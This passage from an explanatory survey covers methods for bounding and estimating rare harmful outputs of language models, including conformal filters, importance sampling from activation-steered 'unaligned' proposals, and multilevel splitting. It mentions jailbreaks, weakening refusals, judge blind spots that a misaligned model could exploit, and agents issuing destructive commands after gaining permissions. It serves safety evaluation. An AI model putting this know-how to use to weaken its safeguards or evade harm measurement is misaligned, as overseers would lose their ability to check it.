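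If the held-out safe answers and a new safe answer are exchangeable, the filter disturbs the new answer with a probability of at most 5%. This probability is also an average over possible held-out sets. With 999 held-out answers and no tied values, the actual rate is between about 3.7% and 6.4% for 95% of those sets. In the experiments, the measured rate closely followed the target.

The theorem does not limit harmful answers. A value network that outputs random numbers would satisfy it by disturbing 5% of safe answers, but would disturb only about 5% of harmful ones. On the BeaverTails prompts, the filter raised the share of harmless answers from 86% to 92.5%, with the limit on disturbed safe answers set at 65%. The remaining 7.5% was measured on those prompts, and no theorem rules out a higher share on others.

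**A cap on how far a model may move.** Prinster, Fannjiang and colleagues (2026), in *Conformal Policy Control*, start with a model whose risk is known to be acceptable and a newer one that performs better but may be unsafe. If π is the safe model and q the new one, they sample from

min( q(s | x), ρ · π(s | x) ), rescaled to sum to one.

The cap ρ limits how much more likely any answer can become than it was under the safe model. Raising it moves the result from the safe model toward the new one. In conditioning, 1/Z sets a similar limit, but here the developer chooses it. The developer estimates the risk at each cap by reweighting the safe model's past results, then raises the cap from its smallest value and stops before the estimate first exceeds α.

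Risk need not rise steadily with ρ, so the usual proof fails. Their theorem instead bounds the expected loss by

α + max(α, B − α) · ε,

where ε measures how much the chosen cap would change, in relative terms, if one held-out example were different. With α = 0.1, B = 1 and ε = 0.01, the bound is 0.109, which is perfectly usable. With α at one in a million and the same ε, it is about 1%. The exact weights are also too expensive to compute, so the experiments use approximations.

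In one experiment, a small language model proposed 32-token sequences in a test problem modelled on biomolecular design. Without a cap, more than 80% of its proposals were soon infeasible. The cap kept the rate under control, and targets somewhat above 60% led to slightly better designs than no cap, probably because the model wasted fewer attempts. These targets are far above the risk levels one would want for dangerous chemistry advice.

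### Ordinary users and attackers

Prinster and colleagues argue that an average guarantee is the natural one for deciding whether to deploy a model to a whole population. Their argument is convincing when failures are frequent enough to measure and no single failure is a disaster. A company offering a medical chatbot can reasonably ask for an error rate below 2% over its users' questions. A conformal threshold guarantees that rate without requiring trust in the classifier's scores, and a failed test can stop a bad update before release. Stronger guarantees for each individual prompt would need further assumptions or much more cautious bounds.

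However, the assumptions fail for the inputs that most worry safety researchers. Attackers choose their prompts, so those prompts are not exchangeable with last month's traffic. Prinster and colleagues recommend recalibrating when the mix of prompts changes, but an attacker needs only one successful prompt and may find it before anyone notices a change. Ji and colleagues also leave open whether their theorem applies to jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's safety training.

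Even without attackers, an average can miss the worst cases. Suppose one prompt in 100,000 asks for help with mass poisoning. A held-out set of 10,000 prompts contains no such request 90% of the time. A model that helped with every such request would raise the average risk by only 0.001 percentage points, well within any realistic target, but it would help with 100 of them over ten million conversations.

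A developer could give such answers a much higher loss, but would then need many more held-out prompts to get a tight bound from the conformal formula. If helping a poisoner counts 10,000 times as much as a rude reply, the B/(n + 1) term alone is 10,000/(n + 1). Reducing it to 1% of the loss for a rude reply would take about a million held-out prompts.

Calibrating separately on dangerous requests makes more sense. With 999 held-out poisoning prompts, a developer can certify a failure rate of at most 1% for new prompts from the same source if no more than nine of the 999 fail. The bound would cover the right topic, but not a prompt that someone has rewritten 500 times until it worked.

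## Estimating the unsafe probability that remains

The basic conformal method needs about a million held-out examples to certify a failure rate of one in a million. A developer without that guarantee can still try to measure how often the finished model gives harmful answers.

### Why plain sampling fails

The obvious way to estimate this probability is to sample many answers and count the harmful ones. If one answer in a million is harmful, a sample of 100,000 will contain no harmful answers 90% of the time. Even at a rate of 3 in 100,000, a sample of this size would contain none 5% of the time, so finding none rules out only higher rates with 95% confidence. Ruling out rates above one in a million with the same confidence takes about three million answers, all of them harmless, and measuring a rate of one in a million to within 10% takes about 100 million.

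Small samples can make a model look much safer than it is. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) sent 313 harmful requests to five safety-trained chat models and drew 10,000 answers to each request. The requests came from StrongREJECT, a standard benchmark, and contained no jailbreaks. The table compares these samples with a single answer per request, generated by always choosing the most likely token.

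| Model | Requests with a harmful single answer | Requests with at least one harmful answer in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

### Sampling from a less safe version of the model

Earlier sections conditioned a model on being harmless. To measure harm, one conditions the finished model on being harmful. In this section, let p0 stand for the finished model and A for the property "harmful". The normalising constant Z is then the probability of a harmful answer, which is the number the developer wants. Importance weights average to Z under any proposal q that can write every harmful answer, so with K samples

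Z ≈ (1/K) · Σ 1[answer i is harmful] · p0(answer i) / q(answer i).

Suppose the finished model gives a harmful answer once in a million times, and the proposal makes every harmful answer 100,000 times as likely. One sample in ten is then harmful, and each harmful sample has a weight of 0.00001. A run of 1,000 samples contains about 100 harmful ones, which gives an estimate of 100 × 0.00001/1,000, or one in a million. The typical error is 9.5%. Plain sampling would need about 110 million answers to be as precise.

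The ideal proposal is again the posterior σ, here the finished model conditioned on harm. Practical methods approximate it.

Angell and colleagues build the proposal q by shifting the internal activations of the model they are measuring, p0, so that it refuses less often. This requires access to the model's parameters. A stronger shift produces more harmful answers, but they differ more from the ones the original model would write, so the importance weights vary more. Two other settings keep the proposal close to the original model. One mixes the original model's probabilities into the proposal's at every token. The other switches back to the original model after the first few tokens, so later tokens do not affect the importance weight. Switching back should work well if safety training mainly changed how answers begin, as Qi and colleagues found.

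The researchers choose the settings using 10% of the requests. They sample answers with many random combinations of settings and use importance weights to estimate which combination gives the proposal with the smallest forward KL divergence from σ. They then use that proposal for all the requests.

With 1,000 importance samples per request, most estimates were close to those from 10,000 plain samples. Angell and colleagues estimate that importance sampling needs 10 to 20 times fewer samples, and report that 500 are enough to measure probabilities of around one in 10,000. They also measured hallucination and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) in two models, using 20 leading questions for each trait. Importance sampling was at least as accurate as plain sampling at every sample size, and its advantage was larger for sycophancy, the rarer trait.

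The reference values are too imprecise to test smaller probabilities. If one of 10,000 answers is harmful, the 95% confidence interval for the true rate runs from about 0.03 to 5.6 in 10,000. The comparison also leaves out requests for which plain sampling found no harmful answer. The smallest estimates, such as 5 in a trillion for Phi-4 on one request, therefore have no independent check.

*Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (Yang, Mittal and colleagues, 2026) estimates the probability of much rarer events by training the proposal's weights. In each round, the current proposal generates a batch of answers, and the algorithm updates the weights to raise a surrogate score, a differentiable quantity that tends to rise as the event becomes more likely. A penalty discourages large departures from the original model, and the algorithm uses the effective sample size to adjust the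 penalty's strength. After training, the proposal is fixed and supplies the samples for the estimate. The method needs no examples of the event, unlike Angell and colleagues' proposals and Zhao and colleagues' contrastive twists.

The researchers tested GPT-2 Small, with about 120 million parameters, and a Gemma-2 model with about 2.6 billion. They used more than 300 events with independently estimated reference probabilities, some as low as one in a billion. For events defined by the presence of tokens, with probabilities from 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁹, the method was on average more than 800 times as efficient as plain sampling, with training included. With 128 samples per estimate on GPT-2, the 95th-percentile error for events below 10⁻⁷ averaged 1.2 orders of magnitude, a factor of about 16. Such estimates are coarse but can distinguish one in a thousand from one in ten million. Harm that only a judge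 can recognise may be harder to measure than these events, which the researchers chose because they could verify the probabilities.

Dorman, Gillman and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models*, repeatedly make local changes to existing texts to sample from a version of the model tilted towards high scores, without training a proposal. They measured extreme readability scores in a model trained on the TinyStories dataset. When Yang and colleagues tried this approach on events with verified probabilities below about 10⁻⁵, it never produced any of those events. They attribute this to the local changes, which rarely turn one kind of text into a very different one.

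### Splitting a rare event into likelier ones

If a score measures how severe an outcome is, one can reach a rare outcome in stages. For thresholds L_1 < L_2 < … < L_m,

P(score ≥ L_m) = P(score ≥ L_1) · P(score ≥ L_2 | score ≥ L_1) · … · P(score ≥ L_m | score ≥ L_m−1).

An event with a probability of one in a million can become six steps of one in ten. The standard algorithm works as follows:

1. Draw N samples and score them.
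2. Set a threshold that a tenth of them pass, and drop the rest.
3. Generate N new samples by making random changes to the survivors. Reject any change that falls below the threshold, and accept the others by a rule that preserves the original distribution's proportions.
4. Repeat until enough samples reach the final threshold, then multiply the fractions that passed.

With 1,000 independent samples per stage, each fraction has a typical error of 9.5% and the product of six has an error of about 23%. The six stages take 6,000 samples in total, whereas plain sampling would need about 18 million for the same error. In practice, samples that descend from the same survivor resemble each other, so the error is larger.

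*Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati et al., 2026) uses such a chain to search over prompts. Its method, RARETRAP, draws a random point in a low-dimensional space and turns it into a prompt by a fixed rule based on another model's numerical representations of tokens. Small changes to the point produce new prompts. The method requires only the tested model's answers, so it also works on proprietary models.

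Eshra and colleagues measured excessively long answers and degenerate repetition in ten open-weight models, and excessive length in GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. Some estimates used as few as 200 evaluations. If those were split into two independent stages of 100, and a tenth of the evaluations passed each stage, the typical relative error would be about 42%. The estimates also varied substantially with the distribution of prompts, which need not resemble what users write. The researchers therefore present the estimates as reference measures for comparing models, rather than as rates to expect in deployment.

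Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, run the chain on a network's internal activations instead of on text. They estimate the probability that a random input makes a given token the model's top choice, for probabilities between 10⁻⁵ and 10⁻⁹ in transformers with one, two or four layers. Searching over texts often finds no input that triggers the rarest tokens, so the estimate is zero. Activations are continuous, so the sampler can approach the event gradually. However, the method samples from a distribution fitted to the activations, and a poor fit biases the estimate.

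All these chains need a score that rises before the event happens. Yang and colleagues point out that a yes-or-no event, such as whether an agent deleted important data, may have no natural measure of progress. The exact h-function would be the ideal score, but its value before the first token is Z, the quantity being estimated. A learned twist can be used instead, trained in stages if the event is rare.

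*Adaptive Multilevel Twisted Sequential Monte Carlo for Rare Events Estimation in Language Models*, an August 2026 preprint by Liu, Wu, Summa and Zheng, combines adaptive levels with twisted sequential Monte Carlo. The same four researchers and Didier later developed a method that needs no trained proposal or twist, presented in *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026).

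### Reallocating samples among partial answers

In the weighted ensemble method, the finished model writes every token. The algorithm pauses at checkpoints and sorts the partial answers into groups. It then makes about the same number of copies from each group, choosing members at random in proportion to their weights, and divides the group's total weight equally among the copies.

Suppose 1,000 partial answers each have a weight of 0.001, and ten of them, with a total weight of 0.01, look likely to become harmful. If 500 copies of these ten share that weight equally, each copy has a weight of 0.00002. If 2% of the copies become harmful answers, those ten answers add 10 × 0.00002 = 0.0002 to the estimate. Without the extra copies, the original ten would have produced 0.2 harmful answers on average.

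The estimate is unbiased however the algorithm forms the groups, because copying preserves each partial answer's expected weight, but good groups reduce the variance. A judge's score is a poor basis for grouping early on because the text may not yet contain anything harmful. Liu and colleagues therefore first group partial answers by the similarity of their internal representations, then switch to the judge's score later. As in sequential Monte Carlo, copying cannot recover an opening that none of the partial answers contains.

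They first tested the method on toxic stories from TinyStories-33M, with 14,336 samples per run. For one prompt, about a million plain samples gave a reference probability of 1.24 × 10⁻⁵. Averaged over repeated runs, the estimates from three versions that used internal representations were within 5% of this value, while twisted sequential Monte Carlo was off by 10.5% and Angell and colleagues' method by 34.7%. But the reference comes from only 13 toxic stories, so its typical error is 28%, which is too large to rank the methods this finely.

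Individual runs were also unreliable. The best version's standard deviation was about 1.6 times its average estimate, which made it only 2.2 times as efficient as plain sampling. By the same calculation, both competing methods varied more than plain sampling would have. The best version's advantage is clearer in how rarely it missed unsafe outputs entirely. About 3% of its runs returned zero, while plain sampling would do so about 84% of the time.

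The second test used Llama-3.1-8B and harmful requests from StrongREJECT, with 1,024 samples per run and 10,000 plain samples as the reference. The table gives the average over five runs for the version of the weighted ensemble method that switches from internal representations to the judge's score.

| Type of request | Reference | Twisted sequential Monte Carlo | Angell and colleagues' method | Weighted ensemble |
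|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disinformation | 2.59% | 1.18% | 1.79% | 2.23% |
| Hate and harassment | 3.79% | 0.79% | 2.13% | 3.19% |
| Illegal goods | 0.25% | 0% | 0.57% | 0.31% |

The weighted ensemble was closest each time, but the first two events are not very rare. With the same budget, plain sampling would have varied between runs about as much as the ensemble on disinformation and somewhat less on hate and harassment. The ensemble clearly varied less only on illegal goods, where its variation was less than half that of plain sampling.

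### Why an unbiased estimate is usually too low

An unbiased estimator is right on average, but a single run usually underestimates the unsafe probability if the proposal distribution misses a kind of failure.

Suppose the finished model gives harmful answers in two ways, with a total probability of one in a million. It complies openly with probability 4 × 10⁻⁷, and apologises before giving the dangerous details with probability 6 × 10⁻⁷. The proposal complies openly 10% of the time but apologises first only once in a million times. In a run of 1,000 samples:

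| What the run contains | Chance | Typical estimate |
|---|---|---|
| open compliance only | 99.9% | 0.4 in a million |
| also one harmful answer with an apology | 0.1% | 600 in a million |

The average estimate is one in a million, as it should be, but nearly every run gives an estimate 60% too low. Repeating the run gives false reassurance, because the low estimates agree to within about 10%.

Yang and colleagues give a formula that separates the two sources of error. Let r be the proposal's chance of a harmful answer, and let χ² be the chi-square divergence between the finished model's harmful answers and the proposal's. The variance of the estimate, divided by Z², is

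(1/K) · [ (1 − r)/r + χ²/r ].

In the example, the first term in the brackets is 9 and the second is about 360,000, so the true standard error is 19 times Z, compared with 32 times Z for plain sampling with the same number of answers. But a typical run would show only the first term, because the second comes almost entirely from answers missing from the run. For the same reason, a high effective sample size cannot prove that the proposal covers every kind of failure.

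The surrogate score in Yang and colleagues' method can cause the same problem. For an agent that gains elevated permissions and then issues a destructive command, they suggest a surrogate that rewards the command alone. This wastes some samples on attempts without elevated permissions, but the later exact check discards them. A surrogate that did not reward one way of issuing the command would be worse, because the penalty cannot recover failures that the surrogate never leads to.

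After sampling, Liu and colleagues widened the definition of harm by lowering the toxicity threshold for stories from 5 to 3, which raised the reference probability from 4.4 × 10⁻⁵ to 2.9 × 10⁻⁴. Estimates from reused samples were about 60% too low for both twisted sequential Monte Carlo and Angell and colleagues' method, because their proposals targeted the more toxic stories. The weighted ensemble's estimates were within 1% to 14% of the reference probability.

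Drawing half the samples from the finished model itself caps every weight at 2, which limits the occasional huge overestimate. But the typical estimate is still too low, because 500 plain samples without an apologetic failure rule out only rates above 0.6%.

Judge errors can make the estimate too high or too low. If harm occurs once in a million answers but the judge also flags one harmless answer in 10,000, even a perfect estimator returns a rate about 100 times too high. Angell and colleagues warn that a sufficiently capable misaligned model could also cause harm that the judge doesn't detect.

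### Testing the estimators

A fair test of an estimator needs events whose probabilities are known independently. It also needs an error measure suited to estimates that are usually slightly low and occasionally far too high. Mean squared error depends heavily on the rare overestimates, which may not occur in a test of 100 runs.

Yang and colleagues instead report the error, in orders of magnitude, that 95% of runs stay within. In the example with two kinds of failure, this would be about 0.5. The measure describes the accuracy a developer will normally get, but leaves out the worst 5% of runs.

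Parulekar and Liu address two further problems. Errors on a logarithmic scale are infinite when an estimate is zero, and underestimating a danger may be worse than overestimating it. If u is the true probability and v the estimate, their loss is

∫ from u to v of (t − u) / (t + ε)^α dt.

The small constant ε keeps the loss finite at v = 0, and α determines how much worse it is to underestimate. They multiply the loss by u^(α−2) so that a tenfold error counts about equally for common and rare events. With ε close to zero, the losses are:

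| α | Estimate ten times too high | Estimate ten times too low |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 2.96 | 2.96 |
| 2 | 1.40 | 6.70 |

The choice of α can reverse how two methods rank. With roughly symmetric penalties, Parulekar and Liu's method beat the strongest earlier one on the one-layer and four-layer models and nearly tied with it on the two-layer model. With strong penalties for underestimates, the earlier method could score better because it tends to overestimate. A developer should therefore choose α before seeing the results. A consistently high estimate may be safer to use when deciding about a catastrophic risk, but it cannot show that a model is safe enough to release.

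### One prompt or many

Angell, Yang, Dorman, Liu and their colleagues all fix the prompt and estimate a probability over the model's answers. Eshra and colleagues and Parulekar and Liu estimate a probability over inputs for a model that always chooses the most likely token. This setting comes from *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (2024), by Wu and Hilton. If a model answers every prompt harmfully once in 1,000 tries but its most likely answer is always safe, the probability over answers is 0.1% and the probability over inputs is zero.

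A deployed chatbot's overall rate of harmful answers is the average of R(x) over the prompts users send, where R(x) is the chance of a harmful answer to prompt x. A precise estimate for one prompt may be a poor guide to this average. When Angell and colleagues had another model reword 309 of the StrongREJECT requests 25 times each, without trying to make them more effective, the estimated risk often changed by several orders of magnitude. On one request, Qwen2.5-7B's estimated risk rose from 0.02% to 45% for the most harmful rewording.

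They use the estimates for many prompts to forecast the worst case. If F(τ) is the share of prompts with a risk of at most τ, the chance that at least one of n new prompts has a higher risk is

1 − F(τ)^n.

If one prompt in 1,000 has a risk above 10%, a batch of 1,000 new prompts contains at least one such prompt 63% of the time. To test such forecasts, Angell and colleagues used a random 30% of the 7,725 reworded requests to predict the worst case among the rest. The predictions were accurate, but a random split usually puts rewordings of the same request on both sides. Predicting the risk of new kinds of request would be a harder test.
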